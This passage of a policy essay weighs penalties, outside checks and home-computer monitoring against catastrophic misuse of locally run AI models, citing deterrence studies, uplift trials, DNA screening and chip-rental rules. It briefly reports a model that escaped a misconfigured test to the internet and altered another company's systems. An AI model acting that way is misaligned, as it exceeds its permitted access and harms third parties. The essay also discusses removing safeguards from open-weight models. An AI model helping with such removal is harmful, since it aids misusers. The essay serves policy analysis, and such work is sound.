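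His general remedy is preventive policing good enough to stop almost anyone who starts preparing such an attack. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world economic output. Officials could see whatever people typed into their computers, so this would go well beyond endpoint monitoring.

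Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the world isn't vulnerable in this way. He also doesn't say whether the protection would justify the risks of universal surveillance, which could help a despotic government survive or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. But he doubts that governments could wait for clear evidence of a black ball, because building a surveillance system would take years and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. He suggests that a state could build the system and leave it mostly unused, but concedes that even this would make oppression more likely.

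He accepts after-the-fact enforcement for other dangers. In his example of a much worse form of global warming, emissions take time to build up, so governments could hold polluters accountable later, even if a few escaped punishment. His argument against relying on penalties therefore applies to harms that one person or a small group can cause in a single act. Someone who prefers penalties can accept this argument and still deny that local AI makes such harms possible.

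### Posner on police powers

Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) covers asteroid strikes, particle physics accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. In the chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, he says that the law does little to control such risks, and that lawyers may even be making a catastrophe more likely by exaggerating how much vigorous measures against terrorism would harm civil liberties. The measures he discusses for bioterrorism include more police powers and tighter control over some areas of research. Stone points out in *Anti-Prognostication* (2005) that Posner offers his proposals as hypotheticals for discussion.

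Posner checks whether governments are doing enough to prevent a disaster by dividing what they spend each year by what the disaster would cost. The result is the yearly chance of disaster at which that spending would be about right. His worst bioterrorist attack kills 100 million Americans. At $7 million a life, the loss is $700 trillion, which he raises to $1 quadrillion for other harm. The United States was spending about $2 billion a year on this threat, which would be about right if the chance of such an attack were two in a million each year. He thinks the real chance is much higher, so the government should do more.

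In *The Big One* (2007), a review of Posner's book, Parson guesses that the yearly chance of a bioterrorist attack is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, though he says no well-founded estimate exists. Over a century, the higher figure gives a 63 percent chance of an attack and the lower one gives 1 percent. Parson also shows that Posner's method doesn't determine how much to spend, because if nothing could reduce the risk, the right amount would be zero, however terrible the attack. More spending isn't the main remedy for bioterrorism anyway, since most of the proposals restrict what people may do.

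Posner addressed the conflict with civil liberties in *The Religion of Civil Liberties* (2004), a guest post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports. Britain's highest court had just ruled against a law that let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. One of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, had written that laws like this one threatened the life of the nation and terrorism did not. Posner replied that terrorists might eventually kill millions of people, and that the government's response to a large attack on Britain would leave few civil liberties intact.

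Brian Leiter, the philosopher who runs the blog, sided with Hoffmann, saying that officials too often have bad motives and the public needs firm rules to restrain them. He also thought that proper airport security alone would have prevented the attacks of 11 September 2001, with no loss of civil liberties. Parson takes a position between them. He agrees with Posner that a catastrophic attack would bring restrictions far more severe than anything yet proposed, and that some increase in police powers may be justified. But he thinks advocates of security have not shown that they respect civil liberties, and he is "deeply skeptical" about whom to trust with the decisions.

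Posner's point about the aftermath is a problem for people who favour penalties because they dislike surveillance. If someone used a local model to kill thousands of people, legislators would probably demand monitoring of private computers within weeks, and would write the rules in a panic.

### How far deterrence changes the odds

Suppose ten people a year try to cause a catastrophe, each with a 1 percent chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is 0.99^10, or about 90 percent, so the yearly risk is about 10 percent. Over ten years there are 100 attempts, and the risk that at least one succeeds is 63 percent. If the threat of punishment deters half of these people, there are 50 attempts and the risk is still about 40 percent.

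These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on one of them. The table repeats the calculation for different chances of success.

| Each attacker's chance of success | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years | Ten-year risk if half are deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.997% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 39.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

In the bottom row, where success is a thousand times less likely than in the middle row, deterring half of the attackers halves a risk that was already small. In the top row, it makes almost no difference. Penalties therefore cut the risk by the largest proportion when an attack is very unlikely to succeed. In the middle row, the state would have to prevent 99 of the 100 attempts to bring the ten-year risk down to 1 percent, and there is no evidence that the threat of punishment can do that.

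An AI model could also matter by raising each attacker's chance of success. If it doubled that chance from 1 to 2 percent, the ten-year risk would rise from 63 to 87 percent, and deterring half of the attackers would only bring it back to about 64 percent. If it doubled the chance from 0.001 to 0.002 percent, the ten-year risk would rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. That is still small, but it is a lot if the catastrophe would kill millions.

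Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be attackers, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would cut the risk from a black-ball technology by only 5 to 10 percent. He assumes that the technology already lets an ordinary person kill at least a million people, and that nobody knows how much worse it could get. Devastating civilisation might take a thousand attackers, a hundred, ten or one, and he treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two is about three-tenths of a tenfold step, so if the uncertainty covers three to six such steps, the risk falls by 5 to 10 percent.

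The simple model assumes that attempts are independent, but a near miss would bring more police, and a successful attack would change the conditions for any later attempt. It also assumes that all attackers are equally capable, when most would have no chance of success and a few might have a good one. Even so, the model's lesson that a small yearly chance adds up over time applies to real risks. Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, gives the example of the New Orleans flood of 2005. Engineers had put the yearly chance at 0.33 percent, which comes to almost 10 percent over thirty years.

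### Whether threats deter terrorists

A Hoover Institution essay calls deterrence an important tool against terrorists but argues, without measuring the effect, that people willing to kill themselves are unlikely to respond to direct threats. Researchers have measured how terrorists respond to punishment and force, but mostly for hijackings, shootings and bombings that killed far fewer people than the attacks Bostrom has in mind.

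Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley (2006) searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven evaluations of counter-terrorism measures that were even moderately rigorous. Metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings. Harsher punishment for hijackers had no detectable effect, and military retaliation sometimes led to more attacks in the short term.

Research on hijacking also found a difference between terrorists and other offenders. Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero (2005) used 1,101 attempted hijackings around the world between 1931 and 2003 to estimate how the risk of a new attempt changed after governments introduced each countermeasure. Hijackings became less frequent after airports began screening passengers, and fewer hijackers headed for Cuba after it made hijacking a crime. But the measures did not significantly reduce attempts by terrorists,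 only those by other offenders, such as extortionists and people who wanted transport.

LaFree, Dugan and Raven Korte (2009) examined six prominent British actions against republican terrorists in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992, including a curfew and imprisonment without trial. They tested whether the next attack tended to come sooner or later after each action. They found deterrence in only one case, Operation Motorman, a large deployment of troops in 1972. Overall, they found stronger evidence for a backlash, in which the government's action led to more violence, than for deterrence.

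Dugan and Erica Chenoweth (2012) found something similar in Israel. They used news reports to classify the Israeli government's actions towards Palestinians from 1987 to 2004 as repressive or conciliatory, and compared them with the number of later attacks. Repressive actions were followed by either no change in attacks or an increase, while conciliatory actions were generally followed by a decrease. In both studies, governments may have cracked down when they already expected violence to get worse, which would make the crackdowns look more harmful than they were.

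Threats can deter some suicide attackers, because they care about the people they leave behind. Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor (2015) studied Israel's demolition of Palestinian homes during the second intifada, the uprising that began in 2000. When the army demolished the homes of suicide attackers and their helpers, fewer attackers came from the surrounding district, although the apparent effect faded quickly. When it demolished homes because of their location, whatever the owners had done, the number of attackers rose. Many lawyers regard the first policy as illegal collective punishment, and a country that punishes only the guilty couldn't adopt it.

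These results don't fully apply to someone misusing a model at home. Curfews and demolitions affect whole communities, so they can create new enemies and are more likely to provoke a backlash than prosecuting one person for preparing an attack. Backlash could be a larger problem for monitoring everyone's computers or raiding people who only downloaded a model.

Groups are also easier to deter than individuals. A suicide attacker often depends on organisers, suppliers and technicians who don't want to die or go to prison, and any of them can refuse to help. If a capable model replaced some of these helpers, the attacker would depend less on people who respond to threats. Offences of preparation and possession still allow courts to imprison someone before an attack, but only if the police find out in time.

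### Amodei's claim about biology

*Uplift* is how much a tool raises a person's chance of carrying out a harmful act, compared with not having the tool. Local AI matters to the catastrophe objection only if it gives substantial uplift to people who want to kill on a large scale.

In Anthropic's reply to the open letter, Dario Amodei explained why he worries most about biology. He suspects that sufficiently capable models could help people quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons using widely available materials. Defending against them would take years even in the best case. He compares such a defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the development of Covid-19 vaccines. Regulators in Britain and the United States first authorised those vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and vaccinating most of the world took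 much longer.

Amodei presents this as a worry and thinks testing should show whether it is justified. His claim about defence is better supported than his claim about attackers, because the Covid-19 timetable is on record. The claim about attackers is a prediction of what future models will let people do in a laboratory. AI might also speed up vaccine development, but people would still have to manufacture and distribute the vaccine.

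### What the laboratory trial found

The best evidence so far on novices comes from a randomised trial by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026). Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of biology tasks that together resembled the laboratory work involved in producing a virus. One group could use AI models as well as the internet, and the other had only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the people running the study did not know which group each participant was in.

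About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the internet group, but so few people finished that the difference could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant either. The largest was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without. When the researchers pooled the results, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty ranged from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

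The trial was too small to rule out an uplift that would matter in a catastrophe, though people who doubt the danger can fairly cite its main result. If the 1.4 figure applied to a whole attack, the ten-year risk in the earlier example would rise from 63 to 76 percent when each attacker starts with a 1 percent chance of success. It would rise from 0.1 to 0.14 percent when each starts with a 0.001 percent chance.

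The trial is also out of date, because its participants used models from mid-2025 and the best open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2, have since overtaken those. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. On the other hand, the participants worked in an equipped laboratory, while a real attacker would have to get materials and space without attracting attention, so the trial left out some of the hardest parts of an attack.

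Written tests have tended to show more uplift than laboratory work. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using its Claude Opus 4 model scored 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for those with only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would seriously help someone with basic training, so it released the model with extra safeguards. Hong and colleagues' trial is a good reason not to equate a better plan with a working weapon. But a company running a written test cannot know how many of the remaining obstacles a later model will remove.

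### What testers have found in open-weight models

OpenAI carried out one of the most thorough biological assessments of an open-weight model before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Eric Wallace and colleagues trained the model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, as a determined misuser might after downloading it. The trained model still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model from a few months earlier that the company had judged to be below its high-risk threshold. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models of the time. The test was sensible, but OpenAI was assessing its own product, and stronger open-weight models have come out since.

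A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes a joint study with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. In that study, filtering the data was more than ten times as effective at resisting deliberate retraining as safeguards added after training, which people can remove quickly and cheaply.

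Filtering isn't a complete answer either. Casper and colleagues report that several teams have greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology this way, but that one attempt, on gpt-oss, was ineffective. They suggest that filtering works better when developers remove an entire scientific field rather than a narrow topic. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in a document. Filtering is also up to each developer, and someone who wants help with an attack can choose a capable open-weight model whose developer didn't filter.

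In public tests of hacking ability, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only months behind the best hosted models. But that short lag doesn't mean a cyberattack would be a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a halving of the world's economic output for more than ten years. The NotPetya attack came nowhere near that threshold.

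Bostrom's theory covers a second route to disaster, in which moderate harm becomes so easy to cause that a great many people cause it. Hacking fits this route better than biology does. One disabled hospital is an emergency, but hundreds at once could overwhelm a country's ability to respond. Most hackers want money and want to stay alive, so penalties deter them more than they deter the apocalyptic residual, as long as the police catch enough hackers.

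Defenders also have more time in computer security. If a company uses a hosted model to find a flaw, it may have several months to fix it before an open-weight model can find the same flaw. That only helps if people install the fix. The WannaCry worm reached computers in roughly 150 countries about two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. A vaccine takes much longer to develop than a patch, so a lag of a few months helps less against a new disease.

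### The physical steps

People who think the danger is exaggerated often point out that a model can't handle physical materials. Anyone who wants to make a biological weapon has to get equipment and ingredients and do weeks or months of laboratory work. At each step they may leave records, alarm a supplier or infect themselves. The supplier who reported Larry Wayne Harris's order for plague bacteria knew nothing about his plans.

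This reply applies better to novices who would have to buy everything than to people who already work in a laboratory. According to the Justice Department, the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist who had everything he needed at work, and he went uncharged for almost seven years. Bostrom argues that restricting materials does little once an attack needs only ingredients that are available everywhere, and Amodei expects better models to make such attacks possible in biology. There is no public evidence so far that they have.

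Better models would probably weaken this reply without defeating it. Their advice can reduce mistakes and show someone how to make do with ordinary equipment, but that person would still need a room, materials and time. The reply also depends on someone noticing the preparations in time to prevent the harm. A trace that investigators find a year after an outbreak can help convict the culprit, but it can't prevent the deaths.

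### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both money and the intention to kill on a huge scale. Its thousands of members included trained scientists, and some estimates put its assets at hundreds of millions of dollars. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, these attacks killed nobody. The anthrax came from a harmless strain used in vaccines.

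The cult did more damage with the nerve agent sarin. Its members released the gas in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing 13 and injuring thousands. Both attacks did far less damage than the leaders wanted.

Aum is good evidence that building such weapons was hard for a rich and determined organisation. The case is less encouraging about punishment, because Japan had the death penalty and it did not stop the leaders. After the Matsumoto attack, the police's main suspect was an innocent local man whose wife had been poisoned in it. By the start of 1995, a newspaper had reported that investigators had found traces of sarin by-products near one of the cult's compounds. The police were preparing to raid the cult, and its leaders ordered the subway attack partly to disrupt them, so the prospect of enforcement seems to have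 brought the attack forward. The police raided the compounds two days after the attack, and Japan executed the leader, Shoko Asahara, and twelve followers in 2018.

The case is also less reassuring because the biological attacks failed partly for reasons that AI might change. The cult's scientists made errors that a knowledgeable adviser might have caught. But a model's advice would not necessarily have fixed the cult's secrecy, impatience and poor organisation, or given its members more freedom to question the leader. Al-Qaeda was also seeking biological weapons until the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 disrupted its work, but a police force couldn't use that kind of military response against an unknown person with a laptop.

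### How much the rarity of such attacks proves

Catastrophic terrorist attacks are very rare. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, are the deadliest known act of biological terrorism in modern times. Part of the reason may be that few terrorists have wanted mass deaths. The terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins argued in the 1970s that terrorists wanted a large audience rather than a large number of deaths. Aum and the attacks of 11 September 2001 showed that some terrorists do want to kill many people.

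Experts have also overestimated the danger before. *The Bioterror Threat*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes a 2008 report by an American commission led by former senator Bob Graham, which concluded that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. No terrorist carried out a mass killing with a biological or nuclear weapon in that time. One mistaken forecast at slightly better than even odds proves little, but it is a reason to distrust confident probabilities, including low ones.

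The world has gone 25 years since the anthrax letters without a catastrophic biological attack, which rules out some of the scenarios in the earlier table but not others. If the yearly risk had been 65 percent, as in the top row, such a record would have been practically impossible. With the middle row's risk of about 10 percent, it would have had roughly an 8 percent chance, which is low but not negligible. With the bottom row's risk, it would have been almost certain. The lower risks are therefore more plausible, and counting further back would strengthen that conclusion, although fewer people had the necessary skills and tools in earlier decades.

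This evidence comes from a period when few people had both the skill and the desire to cause a catastrophe. A model that supplied part of the skill would bring those with the desire closer to being able to act on it, and the past record would become a worse guide to the future. So far, trials haven't shown that this has happened for novices. If a trial with current models found that several times as many novices succeeded with AI as without it, the long record without a catastrophe would no longer be a good reason to rely on penalties alone for biology.

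## What can be added without watching private machines?

A person who misuses a model at home still depends on other people. A developer published the model and a website distributed it. Running a large model may require rented chips, and an attack with an engineered virus would probably require DNA from a supplier. Governments can put checks on these businesses without monitoring home computers, much as European governments make sellers report suspicious purchases of explosives precursors. They can also pay informants and make likely targets harder to attack. At the end of 2026, most of these measures are voluntary, cover only some of the people they need to, or exist only as bills.

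### Testing models before release

Pre-release tests measure what a model could help someone do. Testing whether an open-weight model refuses dangerous requests is of limited use, because a misuser can remove its safeguards. Testers can instead remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can still do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues recommend testing models with their safeguards removed, and also releasing them in stages. The developer first offers limited access, watches for unexpected uses, and only then decides whether to publish the weights.

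MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants the same tests for open and closed models. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. Because a contractor had set up a security test wrongly, the model reached the internet during the test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt it from testing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, would let developers release a model more openly the safer it proves in tests. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes letting American developers cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they regularly publish weights that have passed independent tests.

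Testing keeps a dangerous model off the internet only if someone can block its release, and the US government has no general power to do that. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. By mid-August, officials were reportedly preparing to extend the scheme to the most capable open-weight models, which they had at first exempted, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026).

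The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make reviews compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could release the model anyway if the government missed the deadline.

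A deadline like that only works if the government has enough testers. The Commerce Department's testing centre, which assessed GLM-5.2, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in November in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The bill will also lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. One Democrat, Lori Trahan, is rewriting a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand the reporting of safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

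The EU has gone further with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they publish the weights. A voluntary code explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues write that the code encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, because they can hardly monitor the models afterwards. The British government can test models but can't stop a release.

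The easiest way around a national test is to publish from a country that doesn't require one, and many of the strongest open-weight models are already Chinese. Testers can also miss an ability that somebody later brings out with better tools or more training. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that withholding weights mainly hinders weaker attackers, since the strongest can train their own model or steal one. Withholding weights would still be very useful, because a capable model would help weaker attackers most.

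### Sites that distribute weights and companies that host models

Most people get open-weight models from a few large websites, above all Hugging Face. A law could require these sites to remove models altered for crime, check uploads against a list of banned models, and record who downloads the most dangerous ones. MacCarthy thinks banning a model could work because people would have to get it from a site like Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company like Amazon or Google, and American law can reach these companies.

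People could still share copies through foreign sites or file-sharing networks. MacCarthy compares this to the dark web, where criminals trade stolen cards and drugs but ordinary people rarely go. Having to find a copy that way would put off many opportunists, but it would do little to stop ransomware gangs, which already do business on the dark web.

No American law specifically requires a site to check the weights it distributes. Developers can set their own rules, but only 106 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 came with an acceptable-use policy, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). About 61 percent of the 500 had permissive open-source licences, which generally let people use a model for anything. Courts may not enforce a policy that users never agreed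 to, and the developer usually can't see who is breaking it. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for the Chinese military.

Companies that host open-weight models have more control, since they could filter requests, verify customers and keep logs. None of the five hosts that RUSI reviewed (Together AI, Fireworks AI, Groq, DeepInfra and Novita AI) publicly documented a mandatory safety filter on all use. Where they offered filters, customers could generally choose whether to use them and how to set them. Some may do more than they publish, but RUSI points out that nothing compels them to run a filter, and that a criminal can look for a host that doesn't.

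Governments can act quickly against a hosted model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. As Khawam explains, Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A similar order wouldn't affect weights people had already downloaded. The Atlantic Council makes the same criticism of Western limits on Chinese models, which have targeted hosted services such as DeepSeek's app.

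If governments required every host to filter requests, a determined criminal could still rent chips and run the model without a host. Renting enough chips for a frontier model costs tens of thousands of pounds a month, which few opportunists would pay. Avoiding the filter with a smaller model would cost less.

A duty also has to fit what each business can see and control. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, gives the example of California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which required operating system providers to collect users' ages when they set up an account. This made little sense for volunteer-built systems, many of which have no central accounts, so legislators revised the rules to exclude systems that anyone may copy and modify. Similarly, it is reasonable to require a filter from a company that hosts a model, but not from someone who only uploads a file and has no way to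 run a filter.

### Customers who rent computing power

A person who wants to run a large model without buying the hardware has to rent it, and the seller can check who the customer is. The most important new rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, says it issued the rule to stop people getting round limits on chip exports by renting chips in other countries (BIS, 2026).

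Suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in 22 other countries, including China, Russia and Iran. They are also supposed to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, suppliers must resolve the problem before going ahead, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

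The rule will catch few criminals. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. By RUSI's figures, a frontier open-weight model runs on eight newer chips, which together have well under a tenth of that power. A ransomware gang could rent eight chips without coming near the threshold, and the rule doesn't apply to British or American customers. Because the rule is meant to limit Chinese companies, these gaps aren't faults, but a check on misuse would need a much lower threshold and would have to cover everyone. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it doesn't appear to have finalized the proposal.

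Even the new rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export. The bureau had also asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority.

Criminals can get past customer checks with false documents, front companies or stolen accounts. But someone using a false name still leaves records of a payment and a network address, the kind that led the FBI to Tyler Buchanan.

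### Orders for DNA

For biology, checks on DNA suppliers are probably the most useful measure. Laboratories routinely buy DNA made to order. A careful company compares each order with known pathogens and toxins, and if it finds a match, it investigates the customer and the purpose before making anything. Many companies do this voluntarily. Jason Gammack, who runs one of them, calls this "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, and says that companies that skip the checks can win the orders that others refuse.

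The voluntary system has done badly in tests. In 2023, after clearing the exercise with the FBI, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

The White House replaced the American guidelines on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, describes the new policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* When it takes full effect in October 2027, researchers who receive federal money for the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New desktop machines that make DNA will have to block any job that approved screening software hasn't cleared,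 apart from limited offline use. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. This is a strong penalty because a university is easy to find and has a lot to lose.

However, someone working at home with a local model doesn't receive federal research money, so the policy doesn't apply to them. Suppliers may decide to screen all their customers, but nothing requires them to. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays further criticisms from the journal Science. Kevin Esvelt of MIT says that someone could order many short pieces of DNA from different companies and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy leaves out desktop machines already in use, and that a pathogen can be modified without ordering DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the standards agency NIST, which has to verify the screening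 software, will get enough money to do it.

AI also makes screening harder. It can redesign a toxin so that it no longer resembles the entry in the database but may still work. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested screening tools on such redesigned sequences and found that some tools missed many of them. After the toolmakers updated their software, the tools caught about 97 percent of the sequences most likely to work.

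Congress could extend the checks to all suppliers. A Senate bill that Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require them to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), and the House has a similar bill. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in its next term. A California bill would impose similar duties within the state. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers.

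### Rewards for informants

Governments can also pay for information from people who know an offender. Microsoft set up a similar reward fund in 2003. In May 2004 German police arrested Sven Jaschan, an 18-year-old who had written the Sasser computer worm at home, after acquaintances told Microsoft about him. Microsoft later paid two informants a total of $250,000. In 2009 it offered the same sum for information on who wrote the Conficker worm, and nobody seems to have collected it. The FBI's $1 million reward for the Unabomber went to his brother David, although David had come forward mainly to stop the killing.

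Rewards for informants could deter opportunists by raising the chance of being caught. Suppose someone tells three friends what they have done, and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 6 percent. If one report in ten leads to a punishment that costs the offender the equivalent of $200,000, the expected penalty is about $1,200, more than twice the $500 gain in the earlier example. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how informants could deter opportunists even if few people report.

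People can evade informants by telling nobody, which becomes easier as models take over work that used to need accomplices. Rewards also tempt people to exaggerate, or to encourage a crime so that they can report it. The US State Department offers up to $10 million for information about hackers who attack critical infrastructure on behalf of foreign governments, but no government seems to have a reward scheme specifically for misuse of AI models. California's law on frontier AI protects some employees of large developers who report serious dangers, but those employees are unlikely to know what someone does with a downloaded model.

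### Faster patching and other defences

Some defences work even if nobody identifies the attacker. A security update protects a hospital equally well against a foreign intelligence service and a teenager with a local model.

The lag between hosted and open-weight models gives defenders a few months to find and fix flaws, but many don't use that time. Verizon's 2025 review of data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54 percent of the known flaws it tracked in equipment such as firewalls, and the median fix took 32 days. A few months is therefore enough for organisations that install updates. But patching can't stop an attack that uses a flaw the defenders don't know about. RUSI cites a May 2026 report in which Google described criminals preparing a mass attack with such a flaw. Google was highly confident that they had used AI to help exploit it.

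American rules mostly cover the government's own systems. A 2021 CISA directive ordered federal civilian agencies, but not private hospitals or companies, to fix flaws that attackers were already using, normally within two weeks for recent ones. In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws from September 2026, and will require them to provide security updates from December 2027. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues for stronger security standards at energy grids and nuclear facilities. US senators have proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in the 2027 financial year, which would help it support local governments and utilities.

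For biology, Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would help with natural epidemics too.

### Comparing penalties with monitoring that could be built

It is fair to compare penalties with monitoring that somebody could build, which would miss some misusers and accuse many innocent people. Comparing them with a system that sees everything unfairly makes them look hopeless.

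Suppose a government installs detection software on 100 million computers, and 100 of their users are planning a serious crime with a local model. The software catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It produces 99 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in 1,000 is genuine. At ten hours per alert, police would need about 550 full-time investigators for a year. The table shows how these numbers change under different assumptions.

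| Assumption changed | True alerts | False alerts | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Half of the misusers stay offline | 50 | 100,000 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| A second check clears 99% of false alerts and keeps 90% of true ones | 89 | 1,000 | About 1 in 12 |
| The software wrongly flags only one person in a million | 99 | 100 | About 1 in 2 |

A second check would therefore make the alerts manageable for the police, but it would mean looking further into the private activity of 100,000 innocent people. Software that searches for known files may achieve an error rate of one in a million. In 2021 Apple planned to check photos on iPhones against a database of known abuse images before uploading them to its cloud storage, and claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging an account was below one in a trillion a year. Critics said that governments would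 demand searches for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. A government could search for a banned model's weights in a similar way, but people can alter weights or convert them to another format. Working out whether someone intends to misuse a lawful model is much harder, because a criminal and a security researcher may ask it the same questions.

The second row of the table is probably the most realistic. A local model doesn't need an internet connection once someone has downloaded it, so a determined user can run it on an old computer without the detection software. To prevent this, the government would have to ban unmonitored computers and find the ones still in use.

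Even so, this leaky system would catch more misusers than relying on penalties would. If half of these 100 people stayed online, it would catch 50 of them, while police who caught one misuser in 100 by ordinary means would catch one. Someone who opposes monitoring has to argue that catching the other 49 isn't worth the intrusion, or that checks outside the home could catch enough of them.

### The case for watching anyway

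Checks outside the home may get weaker. Rental records help only while a dangerous model needs rented chips, and the models that fit on a gaming PC have been about a year behind the frontier. Checks on model weights have to work before the first copy gets out. DNA-making machines are also letting laboratories make DNA themselves instead of ordering it from a supplier. If a laptop could eventually run a model that gave real help with a weapon, few companies would still be involved in the AI part of the crime. DNA checks and software patching would weaken less because neither depends on where the model runs, although more capable models could make both harder.

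For the worst harms, even a monitoring system that stopped few attacks might be worth its cost. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, and monitoring would stop one such attack in ten. It would save an average of 100 lives a year. At $10 million a life, that is worth $1 billion a year, or $10 for each of the 100 million computers. If the yearly chance were one in 100,000, monitoring would be worth only ten cents a computer, which wouldn't pay for the software.

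This calculation leaves out the loss of everyone's privacy, the harm to people whom the software wrongly accuses, and the danger that a later government would use the system against its opponents. The figure of one attack in ten may also be too high, since people capable of a catastrophic attack are probably better than most at avoiding detection. $1 billion is a hundred times the American testing centre's present budget, so it would be odd to fund monitoring before better tests and DNA checks.

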